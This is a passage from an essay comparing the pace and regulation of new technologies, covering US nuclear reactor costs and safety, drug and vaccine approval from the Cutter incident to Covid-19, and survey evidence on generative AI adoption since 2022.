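Utilities had little evidence of large cost overruns at first. In 1967 and 1968, plants under construction seemed to be running only slightly over budget, and the turnkey plants looked cheap because the manufacturers were absorbing the losses. Montgomery and Quirk found that estimates for new plants began to rise sharply around 1971 and 1972, when the costs of completed plants became available. Orders still rose to 38 in 1972 and were 37 in 1973, partly because coal was also becoming more expensive.

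### Regulation and public trust

The larger reactors also created a new safety problem. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the core can melt if the cooling water escapes. Experts were confident that in small reactors the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, would hold even if this happened. According to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, by Walker and Wellock (2010), larger plants weakened that confidence because their cores produced more heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

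In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could break through containment if the emergency cooling system failed. From then on, safety depended much more on that system, and engineers had done few experiments to show that it would work. Utilities ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967, the years in which the task force was set up and reported.

The AEC had been planning a test reactor to study the problem since the early 1960s, but poor management and design changes delayed it, and the agency diverted money to a newer type of reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The researchers had not expected this result,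 and it cast doubt on the methods used to predict what would happen in an accident. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even withholding them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, it issued interim rules before completing its own review. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency acted hastily to avoid a public debate and licensing delays, and so supported its critics' charge that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety. The AEC had existed before the industry and employed people who understood the danger. Its delay came largely from its priorities and its conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power.

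The regulator also had too much work. The number of plants waiting for construction permits rose from 4 at the end of 1965 to 26 two years later. Applications from 1966 took an average of 12 months, and those from 1970 took 38. Opponents of nuclear power caused some of this delay by contesting applications, but the wait for uncontested plants also grew, from about 9 months to 28.

Meanwhile, the public was becoming less trusting. In the late 1960s, environmentalists attacked the AEC for refusing to regulate the warm water that plants released into rivers and lakes. The AEC replied that the law gave it power only over radiation, but this did not satisfy them. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the agency had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects. By October 1972, 48 plants had suffered construction delays as a result, according to an industry magazine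 that Montgomery and Quirk cite. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, happened on 28 March 1979, in a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

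The NRC responded with new safety requirements, including changes to plants already under construction. GE plants finished after the accident cost an average of $5,971 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, compared with $1,363 for those finished before it. Costs had already been rising for a decade, so the accident cannot be the only reason for the difference. The boom in orders had also ended before the accident, with utilities ordering only 7 reactors and cancelling 16 in 1975 and 1976.

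### Rival explanations of the industry's troubles

Montgomery and Quirk find that until about 1970, costs rose mainly because manufacturers, construction workers and licensing staff could not keep up with so many orders. In a survey published in 1970, utilities reported labour trouble at 28 plants, licensing delays at 25 and late reactor vessels at 21. These problems followed quite directly from the rush to order. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase after 1970 to new safety and environmental requirements, many of which opponents had won through the licensing process.

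Some writers go further and treat excessive regulation as the main cause of rising costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects the idea that costs rose because companies kept changing their designs. Devanney notes that almost all the plants begun between 1964 and 1968 cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, and that some have produced cheap electricity for more than fifty years without harming the public. By the mid-1970s, plants of the same size could cost $10,000 per kilowatt. This is good evidence against the view that the early reactors were bad because companies had built them in a hurry. But it doesn't show which later rules were unnecessary, and some dealt with questions the AEC had left open while licensing larger plants. The argument still affects policy, and the federal government has recently been pushing the NRC to change its rules so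 that companies can build more reactors (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026).

Size probably contributed as well. The EIA estimated how a plant's capacity *S* and construction time *L* affected its cost per kilowatt *C*. Leaving out the other factors, its two equations are

$$\ln C = -0.569\,\ln S + 1.210\,\ln L$$

$$\ln L = 0.732\,\ln S$$

With construction time held constant, a plant 25 percent larger cost 12 percent less per kilowatt, as the manufacturers had expected. But it also took 18 percent longer to build, which raised the cost by 22 percent. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

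$$\ln C = (-0.569 + 1.210 \times 0.732)\,\ln S \approx 0.317\,\ln S$$

so the larger plant cost about 7 percent more per kilowatt overall. The second equation explains only about 30 percent of the variation in construction times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also far too small to account for overruns of 200 percent.

Orders also collapsed because growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to 3 percent in the mid-1970s, while inflation and interest rates rose. In 1974 utilities postponed many plants because they no longer needed the power or could not afford to build. *Nuclear regulation*, a later article from the California Institute of Technology, likewise attributes delays after 1974 to the utilities.

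Competition also did little to find the best kind of reactor. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors, the type that GE and Westinghouse sold, came to dominate although many people considered other designs better. The US Navy had developed them early for submarines, which gave them a lead that other designs could not make up. The choice was partly defensible, because light-water reactors had proved more reliable and economical than the alternatives the AEC tested. But utilities also had little basis for choosing among the companies that sold them, since most had placed their orders before anyone knew what a large reactor cost to build or run.

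## Medicines and vaccines

A drug company cannot normally sell a new medicine until it has shown a regulator that the medicine is safe and works, whereas American utilities ordered very large reactors before anyone had run one. The evidence for a medicine comes mainly from trials on people, usually in three phases. In the first, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can look for obvious harm and choose a dose. A few hundred people take it in the second phase and often thousands in the third, when researchers compare them with a similar group taking a placebo or an existing treatment. New cancer drugs take 6 to 12 years on average from discovery to approval, according to *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, and vaccines typically take 10 to 15, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*.

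The law binds every competitor, so a company can't beat its rivals to market by skipping a trial. This helps explain why drug companies rarely compete by lowering safety standards.

Before 1938, American companies could sell a drug without testing it. In October 1937 one company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against infections, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The historian John Swann, in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, says that the company had checked the taste and colour but not the safety. Reports of deaths arrived within days. Bills to strengthen the law had stalled in Congress, but in 1938 one passed. Companies now had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not act within 60 days.

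### The Cutter incident

A separate 1902 law covered vaccines, and a small laboratory in the Public Health Service enforced it. In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, ran a huge field trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Manufacturers made the vaccine by treating poliovirus with formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone but still produced immunity.

The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory each tested every batch of vaccine for the trial. Two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own, so the organisers postponed the trial by four weeks. They used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories, in California, had also made batches that passed, but no child in the trial received them.

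In August 1954, before anyone knew the results, the Foundation ordered up to 27 million doses to keep the manufacturers producing. The results came on 12 April 1955. At 5:15 that afternoon the health secretary, Oveta Culp Hobby, approved licences for six companies, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025). By the next day the government laboratory had released thirteen batches, four of them from Cutter.

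The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes two years of preparation before the decision. The companies had been sending in samples and records since January so that children might have the vaccine by summer. But the government scientists released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records. They had finished their own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half of the batches, and monkey tests on six.

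The records also had a serious gap, because they covered only the batches a company wanted to sell. The failed batches would have shown that manufacturers quite often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have destroyed it all. The process was unreliable, so safety depended on the final tests, and those could easily miss a small amount of virus. If a fraction *r* of the doses in a batch contain live virus and a laboratory tests *n* doses, the chance that it finds nothing is

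$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

If one dose in 1,000 is infectious and the laboratory tests 100, it will pass the batch 90 percent of the time, even if the test never misses virus in a sample. The batches released that April averaged more than 200,000 doses, so at that rate an average batch would contain over 200 infectious doses. The laboratory would have to test about 3,000 doses to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the virus.

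On 25 and 26 April health officials reported six cases of polio in children who had received Cutter's vaccine. The Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall the vaccine on 27 April, and the company contacted all its distributors in less than an hour. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending polio vaccination nationwide. By late May, doctors had reported 69 cases among some 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 17 per 100,000. The rate among almost five million people who had received other companies' vaccines was less than 1 per 100,000.

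*The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) counted 204 cases and 11 deaths. Of the cases, 79 were in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. The CDC's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* later put the total at 260.

Haste was only one cause of the Cutter incident. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the subject, lists a very dangerous strain of virus, weak tests, a process the manufacturers did not fully understand and an apparently trivial change of filters. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) adds political pressure to license the vaccine and Salk's failure to act on a warning from the Swedish researcher Sven Gard. Rivalry between manufacturers seems to have mattered much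 less than the public's fear of polio.

The government reacted quickly once children fell ill. It set up a national surveillance unit on 28 April, resumed clearing vaccine on 13 May and tightened the testing rules later that month. In June it created a larger regulator, the Division of Biologics Standards. Officials wrote that the vaccine had gone "from the experimental level to large-scale production with unprecedented rapidity". They realized only after the outbreak that their own checks had not kept up.

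A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent, since it had followed the official guidelines, but held it liable for selling a vaccine that caused the disease it should have prevented. Offit argues that this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry. Although liability can make companies more careful, it can also lead them to stop making useful products.

Waiting would also have harmed children. Langmuir and colleagues reported preliminary figures showing that, in New York State that year, 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, compared with 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children. For the almost 450,000 children vaccinated in the state, that difference amounts to about 75 fewer cases of paralysis. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate.

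### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it also relieved morning sickness, and companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell it in the United States.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and it included nothing on the effects of long-term use. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency, but her colleagues supported her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some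 patients taking thalidomide had developed painful nerve damage. Kelsey had studied how drugs pass from a pregnant woman to the fetus, so she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion. The drug came off the German market that month. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

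Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, but thousands of Americans took it anyway. The law barely controlled drugs that companies handed out for research. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for a trial, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA had assumed that the trial involved a few dozen doctors. Seventeen babies harmed by the drug were born in the United States. About ten of their mothers received it through Merrell's trial, and the others obtained it abroad.

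The law that followed grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959, and one former drug company executive told him that some products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, but the industry and the American Medical Association opposed it and the White House did not support it. In July 1962 his staff gave the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to *The Washington Post*. Congress unanimously passed a revised bill in October, but *Orphans in the Market* points out that it lacked most of the measures meant to lower prices.

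The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and had 180 days to decide. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* also lists, among the law's provisions, informed consent from people in trials, regular factory inspections and a review of whether drugs approved since 1938 worked.

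Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a company could have met the new law's requirement to prove that a drug worked. The rules on prior approval and on trials addressed the danger more directly. In 1962, as in 1938, Congress passed a strict law after a disaster, but reformers had been trying to change the law for years. Until the disaster, there had not been enough public pressure to overcome the opposition.

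### The drug lag

In the decade after 1962, the FDA approved an average of 15.7 new drugs a year, compared with 46.2 before. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, but others would have helped people. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell and the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law was keeping good medicines from Americans. Wardell called the delay a "drug lag", because patients in Britain were getting many drugs sooner. More generally, the critics argue that regulators may be too cautious, because a regulator who approves a harmful drug will face angry victims, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it could have saved them.

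*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* tries to measure this cost for cancer, using 27 trials in which a drug lengthened patients' lives. Its estimate of the life-years lost to delay, *L*, is

$$L = m \times N \times t$$

where *m* is the drug's improvement in median survival in years, *N* is the number of people who die of that cancer each year and *t* is the length of the delay in years. For example, a drug that adds three months of life, for a cancer that kills 320,000 people a year, would save 80,000 life-years for each year by which it arrived sooner. The median result across the 27 examples was almost exactly that, 79,920 life-years worldwide.

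This estimate of the harm done by approval rules is probably far too high. It assumes that every dying patient in the world would get the drug immediately and benefit as much as the patients in the trial. It also measures the delay from discovery to approval, which includes years of laboratory work that no regulator required. Finally, the 27 examples are all drugs that turned out to work. Nobody knew that beforehand, and earlier access to the drugs that failed would not have helped patients.

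The FDA's accelerated approval programme gives a more realistic picture. It lets companies sell some drugs on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, while they finish their trials. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that between 2012 and 2020 the programme gave 178,708 patients in Medicare, America's public insurance scheme for older people, earlier access to cancer drugs. These patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. The gain is much smaller than the worldwide estimate suggests, and most of it came from drugs whose benefits later trials confirmed.

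Defenders of slower approval reply that quick reviews miss problems. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that drugs with priority review, which shortens the FDA's own deadline, were twice as likely to need label changes after approval. However, the FDA gives priority to drugs that promise large improvements, and these may be harder to assess at any speed. The same article cites evidence that priority drugs also brought patients greater health gains. So the finding supports caution about fast reviews but doesn't show that slower ones would save more lives.

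### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 vaccine developers cut out much of the usual delay while still running the main trials. Scientists shared the genome of the new coronavirus around 12 January. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, the American company Moderna and government researchers settled on the design of a vaccine on 13 January, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that regulators had authorised at least ten vaccines for some kind of use by the end of the year.

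Researchers had already done some of the work. They knew from studying two related viruses, SARS and MERS, that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a good target for a vaccine. They had also spent years working on methods such as messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions to make that protein, so they could adapt an existing vaccine design to a new virus.

Public money removed another delay. Only about a third of the vaccines for infectious diseases that enter trials reach the public, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, so a company that builds its production lines before the results will waste them about two times in three. Most companies therefore wait. In May 2020 the United States government started Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $18 billion on developing vaccines and buying hundreds of millions of doses before the trials ended. If each of *k* vaccines has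 a one-third chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which is 91 percent for six vaccines. The real odds were less certain, because several of the vaccines relied on the same protein and might have failed together.

The National Foundation had also paid for polio vaccine to be made before the trial ended. The commercial vaccine that children received in 1955 had gone through weaker checks than the vaccine in the trial, and the danger of Cutter's vaccine came from those weaker checks rather than from early manufacture.

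Companies also overlapped their trial phases, preparing for each one while still collecting data from the one before. The FDA advised on trial design in advance and examined results as they arrived. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 argument for faster approval, gives most of the credit to this kind of organisation and to guaranteed purchases. That may be right, but nobody can test how well the same organisation would have worked without the earlier research.

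The pandemic itself shortened the final trials as well. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo, and waited for enough of them to catch Covid-19. Of the first 170 cases, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. As the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was

$$1 - \frac{8}{162} \approx 95\%$$

If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the researchers would have waited about ten times as long for the same number of cases.

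In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed speeding up development by replacing this phase with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes how the idea won many supporters because it promised to save months. But a small trial of healthy young adults would have shown little about older people or uncommon side effects, and Operation Warp Speed instead required large randomised trials, according to *Invited commentary*. Russia, however, approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the final trial had started. The following month nine competing Western drug companies jointly promised not to seek approval without results from large trials.

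The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants in a final trial to be followed for two months after their last dose. Two months of follow-up could not show how long protection lasted or whether harm might appear years later. The main trials also excluded pregnant women, and they could easily miss very rare side effects. In 1976 a swine flu vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, according to the CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns*. At that rate, the formula for testing batches of polio vaccine gives a chance of *e* to the power −0.22, or about 80 percent, of seeing no such case among 22,000 vaccinated people. Following the same people for another five years would hardly have helped, because a harm this rare shows up only when many more people receive the vaccine. In 2021, health agencies monitoring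 millions of people found that the messenger RNA vaccines occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men.

The FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020, when Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. Such authorisation is temporary and requires less evidence than full approval. The FDA granted full approval in August 2021, after Pfizer submitted longer follow-up data.

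## Generative AI since 2022

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, free to anyone with a web browser. The company needed nobody's permission, whereas Pfizer had to run a large trial before Americans could have its Covid-19 vaccine. By August 2026, about three in five working-age Americans used generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or computer code on request, but workers used it in only about one-twentieth of their working hours. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast tend to cite the number of users, and people who doubt it tend to cite the hours.

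### Surveys of American users

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. The economists added questions about generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They modelled the questions on ones that government interviewers had asked about computers in 1984, to compare the two technologies when they were about equally new.

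The survey collected 10,343 responses in August and November 2024. The respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample. The survey company therefore sends invitations so that the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age, education and income, and the economists weight the answers to match government statistics. They also drop people who rush through the questions or won't promise to give their best answers. People who take online surveys for money may well use AI more than others do. However, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the survey's figures for ChatGPT agree closely with those from a survey that recruits people by postal address and includes people without internet access.

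About two years after ChatGPT's release, 39 percent of respondents used generative AI. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported that, by comparison, 20 percent of Americans used the internet two years after its launch, and 20 percent used personal computers after three years. The lead was much smaller at work, where about 27 percent of workers used generative AI in 2024, compared with 25 percent who used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM released its PC.

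These comparisons depend heavily on the starting dates. Counting from 1983, the date Comin and Hobijn use, the internet took more than a decade to reach 20 percent of Americans. The 25 percent figure probably overstates how fast the PC spread, because the 1984 question covered every kind of computer, including terminals attached to the large machines that offices had bought before the PC existed.

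The economists have also revised their results. Their February 2025 draft gave 39 percent for late 2024, and the October 2025 revision gave 45 percent for the same period, so the difference reflects a new estimate rather than growth. The revision also widened the estimated range for the share of working hours from 1–5 percent to 1–7 percent, and still called adoption at work "as fast as" the PC's. The *Management Science* version, which appeared in 2026, changed this to "faster than". The estimate of working time saved stayed at 1.4 percent throughout.

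The survey now runs every quarter. The table combines results from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*; The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*; Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026); Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026); and the economists' own data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. All figures are percentages.

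| | August 2024 | November 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6 | 55.9 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| Workers who use it for their job | – | 40.7 | 45.2 | about 44 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2 | 35.2 | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| Working hours in which workers use it | 4.1 | – | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Working hours it saves | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

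(The tracker does not label the 40.5 percent as use in the past week, but that is the likeliest reading, since it also gives about 44 percent for use at work.)

Most of the figures dipped slightly in August 2026. With about 5,000 people in each survey, the standard error of the difference between two results near 61 percent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.61 \times 0.39}{5000}} \approx 0.01$$

or one percentage point, so chance alone could easily produce the fall from 61.8 to 60.8 percent. The drop in hours is larger in proportion, but a single quarter is too little to show that use has stopped growing.

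The growth since 2024 has been steady but not especially fast. If everyone will eventually use generative AI, the rise from 44.6 to 61.8 percent in 21 months gives the following speed in the logistic formula:

$$b = \frac{1}{1.75}\left(\ln\frac{0.618}{0.382} - \ln\frac{0.446}{0.554}\right) \approx 0.40$$

At that speed, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 11 years, compared with 4.4 years in the hybrid corn example. (A ceiling of 75 percent would shorten it to between six and seven years.) Extended backwards, the same curve would make 29 percent of adults already users on the day ChatGPT came out, so the real curve must have risen very steeply at first and then flattened, as one might expect of a product that people could try in a minute.

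Generative AI's lead over the PC in speed of workplace adoption has grown since 2024. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

### Why other counts differ

Surveys found that at the end of 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the workforce belonged to firms that used AI. Allen, who compared the surveys for the Federal Reserve, attributes most of the difference to what each one measures. The 18 percent comes from a Census Bureau survey that gives every firm equal weight, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share rises when a survey weights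 each firm by its number of employees.

Firm size can't explain the whole gap, though. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Willison charts the Census results up to October 2026, when 40.7 percent of the largest firms used AI, compared with 33.5 percent of firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9 percent with 50 to 99 and 23.8 percent with 20 to 49. Even if the smallest firms matched that last group, the average weighted by employment would be only about 35 percent.

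The wording of the Census Bureau's question probably explains much of the rest. Until late 2025 the bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only for marketing or accounts could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, which raised the measured rate from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Some earlier research had treated the low rate as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

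Surveys of individuals differ for similar reasons. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, which is only one of several generative AI products. Pew's sample also includes people over 64. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, reports that 75 percent of Americans have used generative AI at least once (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*).

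Wham also reports that 30 percent of adults use generative AI every day. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks surveys, reports that about 62 percent of people use generative AI and only a quarter of those, or about 15 percent of people, use it daily. Two of the three surveys that Stanford follows show use at work still rising, while the third shows a fall.

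Estimates of time saved vary even more. In the CCIA survey, workers who use AI say it saves them about six hours a week. In the economists' survey for May 2026, the figure is a little over two hours a week for each worker who had used AI in the past week, assuming a 40-hour week. The economists' figure may be lower partly because the highest answer their survey offers is "more than 4 additional hours". Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 9 percent of workers reported saving at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Eight hours saved by 9 percent of workers would alone equal 1.8 percent of the whole workforce's working time, close to the economists' total for everyone. The economists' survey may therefore be missing much of the effect among the heaviest users. All these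 numbers, however, are people's own guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

Companies' records of use can be misleading too. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees met the target, but 31 percent of their queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

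Evidence from outside the United States is more limited. Microsoft tracks generative AI across 147 economies. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that adoption has stalled in the United States, whereas the economists' survey shows use there rising by almost four points between February and May 2026. By spring 2025, about 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Comin and Mestieri found a similar gap for older technologies.

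### The table of years to 50 million users

A popular table ranks technologies by how long they took to reach 50 million users. Radio took 38 years, television 13 and the internet 4. Newer versions include ChatGPT, with 100 million users in two months. The older figures appeared in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Department of Commerce report that drew on research by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the ChatGPT figure in early 2023 from web-traffic data.

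The figure for radio seems to count homes, although the 1998 report refers to people. About 50 million American homes had a radio in 1960, 38 years after broadcasting took off in 1922. Radio could not have reached that number much sooner, because the country had only about 25 million households in 1922. The 1930 census found radios in about 12 million homes, where nearly 50 million people lived. If people are counted, as they were for the internet, radio probably took about ten years to reach 50 million. In *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), Gisle Hannemyr criticised the table and argued that the internet had not spread markedly faster than radio or television.

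The table also doesn't adjust for population. Fifty million people were about 40 percent of Americans in 1930, whereas 100 million people were little more than 1 percent of the world in 2023. The meaning of "user" changes from row to row. A family that owned a radio had paid for it and probably listened most evenings, while the estimate for ChatGPT includes anyone who visited the site once in a month. People could join the social network Threads with their existing Instagram accounts, so it gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, about twelve times as fast as ChatGPT by this measure.

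Shares of the population make a fairer comparison. CCIA's *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025) calls generative AI "the most rapidly adopted general purpose technology in history", because three in five American adults had used it within three years of release. This may well be true if adoption means trying something at least once and the count starts at release. But buying a car was a much larger commitment than asking a chatbot a question.

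### The case that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They do not expect AI to stop improving, but they think it helps or harms people only when people use it, and that several slow processes must happen before a better model is widely used.

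One of these is invention, the development of new methods such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has been rapid, but think test scores exaggerate its importance. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam for lawyers, but most of a lawyer's work is hard to measure with an exam. Progress may also slow where new knowledge requires experiments on people, as with medicines or economic policy, because society limits how fast anyone can run them.

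Innovation, the work of turning a method into a reliable product, has its own limits on speed. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many cars on the road until a smaller number had driven well. Many organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each firm.

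A company can release software to the whole world in a day, but this does not make its customers learn any faster. People still have to change their habits, and firms have to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the factory owners who gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the adoption figures are inflated by light use. When the first survey found that about 40 percent of adults used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Because a PC cost far more than a chatbot, its early buyers probably used it more, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how many hours people spent at computers in 1984. If the 25 percent of workers who used a computer that year spent a quarter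 of their working time on it, computers accounted for 6.3 percent of all working hours, the same share that generative AI reached in May 2026. Many of those early users were secretaries, who may have spent much more than a quarter of the day at a keyboard.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool that used a more complex model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected in the tests were ones doctors had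 already found. Regulators such as the FDA add further checks, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such fields to remain slow.

### The critics, and the evidence from 2026

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the comparison with the PC, arguing that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. It also objects that surveys of adults leave out AI that runs inside companies' own software and probably miss the heaviest individual users. Its main objection is that slow adoption by institutions reveals little about the technology itself. The essay argues that AI can do the thinking that earlier machines only helped people do, so its eventual effects could be far greater even if it spreads gradually.

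This last argument hardly challenges the claim about speed. The essay even allows that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion". Another critic, Scott Alexander, gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models would not remove the obstacles outside the models, such as regulation, users' habits and the need to reorganise firms. The disagreement is partly about whether sufficiently capable AI could do that reorganising itself, and surveys of current use can't settle it.

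The 2026 data support the claim that most use is light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. In the survey of tasks, Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Four out of five occupations had more than 20 percent of their workers using generative AI, but only one in six had more than 70 percent.

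But use is also deepening faster than the history of electric motors would suggest. The share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI rose by about half between August 2024 and May 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of managers who use it for their jobs rose from 50 to 72 percent in one year. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, by Kemp for Gallup, reports that the share of employees whose organisation had integrated AI tools rose from 41 to 47 percent in one quarter. If surveys miss part of the heaviest use, as Lazer and colleagues' results suggest, these figures are too low.

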